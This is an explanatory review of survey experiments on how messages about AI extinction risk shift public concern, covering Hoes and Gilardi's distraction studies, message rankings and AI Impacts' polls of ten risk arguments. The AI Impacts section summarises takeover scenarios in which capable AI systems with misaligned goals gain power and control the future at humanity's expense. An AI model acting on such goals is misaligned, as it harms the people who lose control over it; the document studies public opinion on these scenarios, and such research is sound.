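# Framing experiments on existential risk from AI: which messages change public concern, and whether the effects replicate

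## What do these experiments compare, and how do they detect a change in concern?

Existential risk from AI is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People who take the risk seriously usually worry that humans will misuse very capable systems, for instance to build weapons, or that the systems themselves will act against human interests and nobody will be able to stop them. Neither catastrophe has happened, so opinions rest largely on arguments, expert views and whatever people happen to read.

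Framing experiments test how much a message can change people's opinions about AI risk. A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes. For example, the same call for regulation can emphasize extinction, lost jobs or children's safety. Researchers show different frames to different people, ask everyone the same questions and compare the answers. This measures the concern people state in a survey, which can differ from what they feel in everyday life or do afterwards.

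### Why people began testing messages

The best-known message about extinction from AI is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers kept the statement short because they thought people found the most severe risks hard to talk about, and they hoped a succinct statement would open up discussion. The statement doesn't explain how or when extinction would happen or propose a policy,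 and it relies on its signatories for authority.

Critics answered that such talk distracts from present harms, which some studies call immediate risks. Alex Hanna and Emily M. Bender, writing in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, pointed to wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, and accused AI companies of steering regulators toward imaginary scenarios. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, had already argued that doomsday risks are real and that people can discuss present harms too. The Center for AI Safety's own press release had also called for action on harms that people already suffer. In May 2026, Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* reported the same charge from Bender.

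The claim that extinction headlines distract the public from present harms can be tested. If it is true, people who have just read such headlines should care less about bias or misinformation than people who have not. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran that test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. A survey of the public can't test the other half of the charge, which concerns legislators.

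Campaigners have a more practical motive, which is to find a message that works. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that politicians respond to issues the public ranks high. They report that people in five countries rank AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, and they think three years of extinction warnings won attention without mobilising anyone. But a message can work in different ways. *Does anyone know who is testing AI Safety public outreach messaging?*, by Yanni, lists several things a test might measure, including which messages people remember, which get them to act, which they like and which catch their attention. A message could easily come first on one of these measures and last on another.

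### The survey experiment

A survey experiment uses two or more versions of a questionnaire, instead of the usual one, and randomly assigns each respondent to a version, as *A narrative review of the application of the survey experiment* explains.

The first of Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments illustrates the design. In February 2024 they recruited 3,000 Americans through Prolific, a website whose members take part in studies for pay, and balanced the sample by gender and ideology. They divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat. A second read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep differences in tone from affecting the comparison, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Everyone then answered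 questions about what AI might do, and the researchers compared the groups' average answers.

In a large enough sample, random assignment makes the groups alike in age, politics, prior fear of AI, and even traits nobody thought to ask about. Any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce must then come from the message. *Surveys in clinical research* makes the same point about randomisation in general. An ordinary poll can't establish cause in this way. If it finds that people who read a lot about AI risk worry more, they may have started reading because they were already worried.

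Two cautions apply to nearly every experiment of this type. First, random assignment can make groups of Prolific members comparable with each other, but it doesn't make them representative of the public, and participants read texts they might have scrolled past at home. Second, the result depends on what the control group saw. If that group read nothing, the measured effect of an extinction headline combines the effect of its content with the effect of being reminded that AI exists. If the control group instead read about AI's benefits, part of the difference may come from that text lowering their concern.

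Here is an invented example of the arithmetic. Suppose 750 people read an extinction article and 750 read nothing, and all of them say how worried they are on a scale from 1 to 5. The control group averages 3.15 and the readers average 3.40, a difference of 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers scatter around the average, is 1.0. The standardised effect, written d, is the difference divided by that scatter:

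d = (3.40 − 3.15) / 1.0 = 0.25

A shift of 0.25 points is about 6% of the four-point distance between 1 and 5. It could mean that a quarter of the readers moved up one point and the rest didn't change, or that every reader became slightly more worried; the average alone doesn't show which happened. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader would report more worry than a randomly chosen non-reader about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if reading had no effect.

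The value of d depends on how much people's answers vary, while the percentage of the scale does not. If people had agreed more closely to begin with, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same quarter of a point would give d = 0.5 but still cover 6% of the scale. The advantage of d is that researchers can use it to compare a study with a five-point scale to one with a ten-point scale.

Whether a measured difference of 0.25 is credible depends on the sample size. With 750 people per group, chance alone would rarely produce a difference larger than about 0.10, so one of 0.25 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 per group, that threshold rises to about 0.39, and the experiment would often fail to detect a true effect of 0.25.

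### Asking the same people twice

A before-and-after survey has no second group and compares people's answers with their own earlier ones. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used this design at a Harvard book talk where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction. The audience answered the same questions on their phones before and after the talk. The design is inexpensive, and its main strength is that it records each person's starting point. Unlike an experiment that questions people only once, it can show who changed their views and in which direction.

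A before-and-after survey of the readers alone cannot show what would have happened without the message. If both groups in the invented example would have averaged 3.00 at the start, then the readers rose by 0.40 and the control group rose by 0.15 without reading anything, perhaps because answering questions about AI catastrophe set them thinking. Without the control group, the full 0.40 would look like the article's effect.

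Demand effects can also distort the results, because people may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Someone who is asked the same question again after an hour-long talk about extinction can easily guess which answer is expected. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to raise their estimates, and that anonymity only partly relieves it. Their audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Of roughly 180 people present, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, but the researchers could match only 89 across both surveys, so it is unknown how the others' estimates would have changed.

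A weaker variant skips the first measurement and asks people afterwards whether their concern has changed. In a pilot by Wilson, who argues for building a mass movement on AI safety, participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then reported increased concern. The figure doesn't show how much their concern rose, and the question is practically a leading one.

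The two designs work well together. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers surveyed people, gave each of them one of five reading packets, and surveyed them again. Four packets varied the type of AI system and whether the language made it sound human. The fifth, "Doomsday", collected articles about severe, large-scale risks, and the researchers included it to check that a single reading session could shift answers at all. When groups get different packets, researchers compare how much each group's answers changed. In the invented example, the difference is 0.40 minus 0.15, which is again 0.25.

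### Ranking messages against each other

Campaigners often prefer MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), in which people repeatedly pick the best and worst messages from small sets. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes that ranged from jobs and children to existential risk. Each of 1,063 Americans saw 15 randomly drawn sets of four and chose the most and least compelling message in each, so each person saw every message about three times. Counting the best and worst picks gives a ranking. People find extremes easy to choose, and they can't rate every message "very convincing" in this format.

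Best-worst scaling also stops participants from saying that nothing convinced them, or that everything did. *Using best-worst scaling to inform policy decisions in Africa* notes that participants must prioritise even when they like all the options. Sawtooth Software's *MaxDiff anchoring* gives the example of a person who eats no sugar but can still name a best and a worst ice cream flavour, with answers that may look just like an enthusiast's. The company's remedy is to add an absolute reference point, so that researchers can see whether the top-ranked message would persuade anybody.

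A MaxDiff ranking can show that people find one message more compelling than another, but not whether either message changed anyone's concern. Even the lowest-ranked message might change it. People are also not especially good judges of what will persuade them, so a message they find compelling may not move them. Focus groups have the same weakness, and their samples are small. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers sessions held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants typically turn a dial up or down as they listen. Such sessions are good for finding phrases that listeners dislike, but they don't provide an estimate of a message's effect on the public.

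### What "concern" can mean

In spring 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, pointed out that respondents could have taken the question to be about how probable the outcome was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. A message can change one of these without changing the others.

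Hoes and Gilardi found that their first study's question about what AI was "capable of causing" mixed likelihood with impact, so they asked about those two separately in the second study and asked all three questions in the third. Support for a policy is a separate measure. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an advocacy group's poll of 1,007 likely US voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A person can want that as a precaution without expecting a disaster.

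| Outcome | What it captures | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely the catastrophe seems | The chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment (Kestin and Soares) |
| Seriousness | How bad it would be | The size of the impact if the outcome occurred (Hoes and Gilardi) |
| Worry | How much it weighs on someone | Worry in daily life about AI's negative effects (Rethink Priorities) |
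| Priority | Its place among other problems | Agreement with the 2023 extinction statement (Rethink Priorities) |
| Policy support | Approval of a measure | An off switch for powerful AI (AI Policy Institute) |
| Action | What someone does or promises to do | Signing a petition (Hoes and Gilardi) |

Two polls from 2023 show that people can agree AI risk deserves attention without worrying much about it. In June, days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, Rethink Priorities put it to 2,407 US adults and weighted the results to match the population. An estimated 59% agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. In the same poll, 68% said they worried about AI in daily life "only a little bit" at most. The April poll had found much the same level of worry. When it asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose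 nuclear war and 4% chose AI. These results are consistent, because it is easy to agree that a danger deserves attention, and most people do so for many dangers they don't worry much about.

Disagreement also needs careful interpretation, because people who reject a statement about AI risk may still worry about AI. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons of people who rejected the statement. Of these, 36% said that other problems mattered more, and 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction. Some of those who denied extinction still thought AI dangerous in other ways, but an experimenter who used the statement as the only outcome would count them as unconcerned.

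When people were asked in June for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the average answer was 26%, but the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. A few very high answers pull the average up. Since experiments usually compare averages, a message that raises a few people's estimates from 20% to 90% can look like one that raised everyone's slightly.

These polls are now out of date. Worry had risen modestly by early 2025, though 56% of the roughly 5,600 adults in a Rethink Priorities survey still worried only a little or not at all. Public fear then rose in September 2026, well after that survey. The polls are still useful for showing the gap between agreeing and worrying.

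### Preregistration and replication

A study that tests several messages on a dozen outcomes is likely to find some effects by chance. Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, so that researchers cannot quietly pick the comparison that came out well. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across their three studies. If no message had any effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, three or four of the 69 tests would still appear to show an effect, on average. Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and readers can check that number because the list of hypotheses is public. Preregistration does not fix leading questions or unrepresentative samples.

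The stronger check is replication, which means repeating a study to see whether the result holds. A direct replication uses the same method with new participants. The third Hoes and Gilardi study comes close to this. It repeated the main measures of the first two, with some changes to the scales, on 4,800 Americans who had taken part in neither. A conceptual replication tests the same idea in a different way. The April 2023 Rethink Priorities poll did this for a YouGov question about pausing some AI research. To reduce demand effects, Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause, whereas one YouGov version had cited more than a thousand, and it added an opposing view. Support was still a majority, at 51%, but lower than the 58–61% in YouGov's versions.

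A replication may fail because the original result was a fluke or because people's views have since changed. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) describes the second possibility in research on crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had found that people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned toward policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" leaned toward social reform. Between 2011 and 2014, participants came to see neighbourhood watch schemes as reform rather than enforcement. When the data were rescored to reflect this change, the original effect reappeared. Rescoring data after a disappointing result is grounds for suspicion, but a new experiment without the neighbourhood watch option also found the effect. Opinion about AI has had far more reason to shift since 2023 than opinion about neighbourhood watch had in those three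 years.

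## Does reading about extinction raise concern, and does it crowd out present harms?

Reading a few headlines about extinction makes people somewhat more willing to say that AI could cause it. The best evidence comes from three experiments Hoes and Gilardi ran in the first half of 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The same experiments tested whether such headlines make people care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They mostly don't, although one result in the second study suggests they do and is too large to ignore.

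### What five headlines change

All three studies used the four groups described earlier. Study 2 followed on 21 May, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 began on 13 June.

Hoes and Gilardi changed their questions between studies to separate likelihood from impact. For the original capability question, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. In Study 2, participants rated from 1 to 10 how likely the outcome was to occur within ten years and how significant it would be if it did. Study 3 included all three questions and measured capability on both scales. Its participants also rated every statement about existential risks, present harms and benefits, whereas in the earlier studies each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

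The table lists the effects that the article's main text reports for the extinction headlines. The share of the scale is each effect divided by four points on the shorter scale and by nine on the longer one. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, and the adjusted p-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect in points | Share of scale | Adjusted p |
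|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability for existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 7.0% | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 6.3% | 0.01 |
| AI's capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 3.4% | 0.25 |
| AI's capability for present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 4.5% | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability for present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 3.0% | 0.22 |
| AI's capability for present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 1.6% | 0.56 |
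| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 4.0% | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.8% | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | −4.7% | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 1.2% | 0.67 |

On the five-point scale, the effect on existential capability was nearly the same size in two different groups of people tested four months apart, which is a good sign that it replicates. On the ten-point scale, the effect was about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.04 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.6 points, or almost 7% of the scale, so the ten-point result is compatible with the five-point results and also with hardly any effect.

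Hoes and Gilardi write that extinction headlines increase concern about catastrophic risks, but the only effects on existential risk in their main text are on ratings of AI's capability. They plot each group's ratings of likelihood and impact in a figure, without stating the size or significance of either effect. What matters most to campaigners is whether readers came to think a catastrophe more probable within ten years, and higher capability ratings don't show that.

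Some of the rise may also have little to do with extinction. In Study 1, the headlines about existential threats also raised AI's perceived capability for present harms by 0.18 points, about two thirds of the increase for existential harm. In Study 3, the increase for present harms on the five-point scale was about half of that for existential harm, but it was not significant after correction. Perhaps reading only about existential threats made people uneasy about AI in general, so they rated every danger a little higher. Comparing them with people who read about present harms, instead of with the control group, would separate this unease from a specific worry about extinction, since both groups had read five worrying things about AI.

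A factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, put ratings of existential and present harms in two distinct clusters. So participants distinguished the two kinds of danger, though unease could still have raised both sets of ratings.

### Which danger worries people more?

Participants in Study 3 rated AI as less capable of causing existential catastrophe than of causing present harms, and they thought catastrophe was less likely, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's press release for the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says respondents are "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes.

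That goes beyond what the ratings show. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post about the study, objects that finding an outcome less likely is different from being less concerned about it. The objection is a good one, because biased algorithms and misinformation already exist, so a sensible respondent will rate them as more likely than extinction regardless of which worries them more.

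The impact ratings are stranger. On average, people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms and of AI's benefits. It is hard to believe that many people think the end of humanity would matter only about as much as job losses. They may have rated everything near the top of the scale, which left no room to rate extinction higher, or they may have rated extinction lower because they didn't expect it, although they were told to suppose that it happened. Either way, the impact question is an imprecise measure, and it produced the only sign of distraction in the three studies.

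### Why critics call extinction talk a distraction

Objections to extinction talk are mostly about who gains power from it. Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the arguments for regulating them. It said the image also lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and excludes other communities.

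In their Scientific American article, Hanna and Bender blamed research from company laboratories, which they consider junk science and which people who fear extinction cite to regulators and the public. Their example of the result is the summer of 2023, when executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender call toothless. In remarks that Tech Policy Lab quoted in 2026, Bender said the companies would rather people didn't look at things such as environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reports the same complaint from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school.

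Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the argument into explicit steps. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. Hype and investment increase.
2. Technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation.
3. AI companies turn public discussion toward future risks.
4. Political leaders write legislation about future systems.

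The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms of today.

Nick Clegg, whom they cite, was Meta's president of global affairs when he also said that current problems deserve full attention and expressed scepticism about speculative predictions. He would have had little reason to argue against extinction talk if it served the whole industry.

None of the four effects concerns what ordinary people worry about. Extending the argument to the public requires a further assumption that attention is limited, so a person who starts to dread extinction becomes less concerned about bias or surveillance. Hoes and Gilardi tested this version under the name "distraction hypothesis".

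The philosopher Huw Price disputes the critics' priorities instead. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a far stricter limit of about 1 in 10 million, taken very roughly from commercial aviation.

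If extinction headlines lowered people's concern about bias, critics would call that a distraction, while someone who accepts Price's principle and thinks the danger of extinction is real might call it a correction. An experiment can measure the shift, but people who disagree about the size of the risks will still disagree about whether the shift is bad. Price sees no need to choose between the two kinds of risk and wants the same community to work on both.

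### Do readers care less about present harms?

The main text reports seven comparisons of how participants who read about extinction and the control group rated present harms. Those who read about extinction gave slightly higher ratings in six. Of these increases, only the 0.18-point one in Study 1 remained statistically significant after correction.

These results give little support to the view that reading about existential risk distracts people from present harms, or to the opposite view that it makes them more concerned about those harms. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes that information about existential risk seems to "clearly increase" concern about immediate risks. The results of Study 1 point that way, but the increases in Study 3 were smaller, and none remained significant after correction.

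In the seventh comparison, from Study 2, extinction readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did. This is the largest effect that the main text reports on a ten-point scale. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the customary threshold of 0.05, but the difference is too small to matter. If the research had ended there, a fair summary would have been that extinction headlines may make present harms seem less important, and perhaps also more likely.

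Study 3 tested this again and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. Judging from the unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Study 3 is therefore evidence against a fall close to 0.42 points, at least among the Americans it sampled and with its version of the questions.

The estimates from Studies 2 and 3 differ by 0.53 points, with a standard error of about 0.2, which is a bigger gap than chance usually produces. Their simple average is a fall of about 0.15 points, less than 2% of the scale, with a range that includes zero. But averaging makes less sense if the two studies measured different things, and they may have. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and the main text doesn't report their results separately from the Americans'.

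The change in procedure could matter too. After reading about extinction, a person may find a biased algorithm less important by comparison. In Study 3 everyone rated all the statements about existential risk, so people in the control group may have made the same comparison without having read a headline. That would shrink the difference between the groups even if the effect were real. This explanation is a conjecture, but researchers could check it with Hoes and Gilardi's public data. Study 3 presented the statements in random order, so some participants should have rated present harms before any statements about extinction.

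The five headlines moved beliefs about existential risk by only 6 or 7% of the scale, but that was enough to test for crowding out on the capability question. If each extra point of concern about existential harm displaced half a point of concern about present harms, the headlines in Study 3 should have lowered the present-harm rating by about 0.12 on the five-point scale. Instead it rose by 0.12, and the 95% range, again worked out from the unadjusted p-value, lies just above zero. Participants answered immediately after a single reading, so the result can't show what years of coverage do.

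The rating scales are a more serious limitation. The critics argue that attention is scarce, but a rating scale doesn't make participants choose where to direct it, so they can give both extinction and misinformation a 9. Someone who rates both equally might still mention only extinction when writing to a member of Congress. Hoes and Gilardi's 19 outcomes did include some that come closer to a choice, namely rankings of the risks, the importance of other societal issues and the signing of a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text reports no effects on these. Message rankings, in which extinction tends to come last, do force a choice, but between messages rather than problems.

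The experiments could also show whether reading about present harms lowers concern about extinction. A commenter on the blog post pointed out that one can't infer this from the published result. The answer matters as much to people who campaign against extinction risk as the original question does to their critics. The experiments included participants who read only about present harms, so the data exist, but the article's text gives no estimate.

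*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes a prominent former critic, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who responded to the paper by admitting to having been wrong about the distraction argument. Narayanan had changed position more than a year earlier, so the paper didn't cause the change. Narayanan also distinguished the worry about individuals' opinions from the worry about the coalitions that influence policy.

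### Newspapers, legislators and funders

Even if reading about extinction doesn't make people less concerned about present harms, attention to extinction could still crowd out those harms in institutions, because newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time.

Existential themes seem to take up little of newspapers' coverage of AI risk, although Hoes and Gilardi describe alarmist coverage as often aligned with them. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an analysis of news coverage from around the world, existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal, cognitive and content-safety risks, in that order, and ahead of environmental ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news coverage with the academic papers in the MIT Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks. Misuse by malicious actors ranks third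 in the papers and second in the news. Misinformation, seventh in the papers, is also more prominent in the news.

These counts are evidence against the idea that extinction had driven present harms out of the newspapers by the time the two analyses appeared. They are weaker evidence about what editors would have printed without the extinction stories. They also give a front-page warning from a famous scientist the same weight as a short item about a chatbot's error. A better test would compare coverage of bias or surveillance during a sudden burst of extinction news, such as the days after the May 2023 statement, with coverage in the weeks before. Both analyses also predate the events of 2026.

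For legislators and funders the evidence consists of examples and trends. Swoboda and colleagues go through the argument's premises and find them largely unsupported:

- Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of extinction does.
- Executives have long dominated policy debates in industries such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down.
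- President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses.
- California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.
- Searches for AI ethics and funding for organisations in that field held steady or grew.

This is reasonable evidence against the strong claim that extinction talk leaves no room for anything else, but weak evidence against the milder claim that it draws some attention away from present harms. Interest of every kind in AI rose after ChatGPT, so attention to present harms could have grown and still have ended up lower than it would have been without the extinction debate. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, one camp might prioritise removing bias from training data while the other considers it useless. They also accept that the UK's AI Safety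 Summit in 2023 emphasised existential risk, which they consider natural for an international meeting. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), makes much the same distinction as Narayanan. It treats the survey experiments as evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether they crowd out those harms in agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. For the critics' view, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure well-documented harms.

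Narayanan also doubts that this has happened, and thinks that people working on AI safety and people working on AI ethics have helped each other's causes since Biden's order, despite their general unwillingness to work together. The blog post that quotes Narayanan claims that the harm ran the other way. It says the politics around AI ethics made "safety" an unwelcome word in the US administration and among many in Congress, which made officials harder to reach about extinction. Both claims are observers' impressions, offered without measurements.

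Experiments could get closer to the institutional question by asking about decisions. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) used a nationally representative survey to test how texts and pictures affect opinion about developing, funding and banning AI. Researchers could give extinction headlines to legislative staff and ask them to divide a fixed budget, or a fixed number of hearings, between existential risk and present harms, which would force a trade-off between the two.

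## Which arguments for catastrophe change people's risk estimates?

Some arguments about how AI could end humanity probably persuade people better than others, but there is little evidence on which ones do. In the largest poll on the question, about two thirds of people gave the same probability of catastrophe before and after reading an argument, and the average probability rose by about one percentage point. Changing how people enter their answer can change the estimate by far more than that.

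### Eleven texts and a question asked twice

Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran four informal polls in 2024 for AI Impacts, a research group best known for its surveys of AI researchers. They had written up ten arguments for existential risk and wanted to know whether the public would also be unmoved by the ones they found weakest. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace calls the project a "small and scrappy poll" without careful analysis or error checking. About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the main round.

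Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5. Finally, they answered the probability question again. The survey also included a control text for comparison.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out each argument as a short series of steps. The argument about competent non-aligned agents is the classic story of AI takeover, in which people build AI systems that pursue goals on their own but fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The systems are highly competent, so they gain the power to achieve their goals and end up controlling the future at humanity's expense.

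The argument about catastrophic tools is that some technologies would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, and that AI speeds up their development and puts them within reach of more people. AI would then raise the risk even if it had no goals and did exactly what its users asked.

The table gives all eleven texts and their rough position in the main round, judged by how much they raised people's estimates.

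| Text | Claim in brief | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to bring about a future that most others would find catastrophic | Top group |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and widens access to them | Top group |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices | Top group |
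| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will surpass humans | Middle |
| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI systems with the wrong goals take control of the future | Middle |
| Loss of control via inferiority | AI decides better than people do, so people hand over most decisions | Middle |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how the systems work, so they are more likely to do unexpected harm | Low |
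| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies the kind of competition that can leave everyone worse off | Low |
| Large impacts | AI will change the world greatly, and large changes bring large risks | Low |
| Music (control) | AI might contribute substantially to music production | Third from bottom |
| Expert opinion | Informed people put a substantial probability on extinction | Bottom |

In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. Excluding the control text, estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Initial estimates were high, averaging 24% with a median of 11%, perhaps partly because "substantially disempowered" can cover outcomes much milder than extinction. The average rise was about 1.3% of the probability scale, whereas the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments moved capability ratings by 6 or 7% of a shorter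 scale. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but a probability seems harder to change than a rating.

Grace noticed that the most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, and that arguments about hostile or superior new agents were less effective. That would make sense if people found it easier to imagine a dictator or terrorist with better tools than to imagine a machine with plans of its own. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective.

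The control text makes these results harder to interpret. Grace and Young used the same sentence to introduce every text as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the control was an argument that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It did poorly at raising risk estimates, but two of the ten real arguments did worse, and participants rated it third most compelling. Grace calls this "a bit of a blow" to the idea that the public can tell arguments from random noise.

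The text is a decent argument that AI will affect music, and participants may have rated it highly for that reason. If so, the ratings of the other texts may not measure persuasion about extinction either. All eleven texts averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, and their ratings were only loosely related to changes in participants' probability estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

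### How much of the ranking is luck?

With 500 participants divided among eleven texts, each text had about 45 readers. At the overall rates, nine of them would raise their risk estimate and seven would lower it, so two or three people could change an argument's rank.

A standard error puts a number on this uncertainty. It is the typical distance between a sample's average and the average that a very large sample would give. Calculating it requires the standard deviation of individual changes, which is assumed here to be 10 percentage points. That is about what one would get if 35% of people changed their answer, typically by 17 points. For one argument with 45 readers:

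standard error = 10 / √45 ≈ 1.5 points

The 95% range extends about two standard errors in each direction, or 2.9 points. If an argument produced a measured rise of 1.3 points, its true effect could be anything from a fall of 1.6 to a rise of 4.2. A comparison between two arguments is less certain still, because both averages contain error:

standard error of the difference = √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 points

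Two arguments would therefore have to differ by more than about 4 points before the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. But even if all eleven texts had the same effect, chance would produce an average gap of nearly 5 points between those with the largest and smallest measured effects.

Pooling the arguments makes a difference slightly easier to detect. The three arguments about human processes had about 136 readers in total, as did the three about new agents. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is about 1.2 points, so a gap would need to exceed about 2.4 points to be statistically significant, almost twice the average rise for all the arguments. Grace also reports the pattern as an observation, not a prediction. The idea that human misuse persuades better than machine takeover is therefore little more than a reasonable hypothesis for a larger study.

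Even the overall rise is uncertain. The percentages imply that about 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If each of the 175 had chosen a direction by coin flip, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

Researchers could feasibly run a poll large enough to rank the arguments. Assuming the same spread, they would need about 400 readers per argument to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points between two arguments. That is about 4,400 people for all eleven texts, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third study.

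### When people read the objections too

In the first round, the arguments led 21 of 40 participants to lower their risk estimate and 7 to raise it, while 12 didn't change theirs. Many of those who lowered their estimate also said they had found the argument fairly compelling. This puzzled Grace and Young, so they kept polling.

Grace and Young now think the counterarguments printed under each argument were the cause. Readers of the argument about a second species, for example, were told that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Readers of the argument about competent agents were told that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which nobody considers an existential risk. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, estimates went up overall.

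A split of 21 to 7 is unlikely to be due to chance, since coin flips would produce one at least as uneven only about 1% of the time. The explanation is less certain, because Grace and Young compared successive polls rather than randomly giving the counterarguments to half of one sample, so something else may have changed between rounds. The evidence also comes almost entirely from comparing the first 40 people with the 500 in the main round, because the other two polls had only about 30 participants between them.

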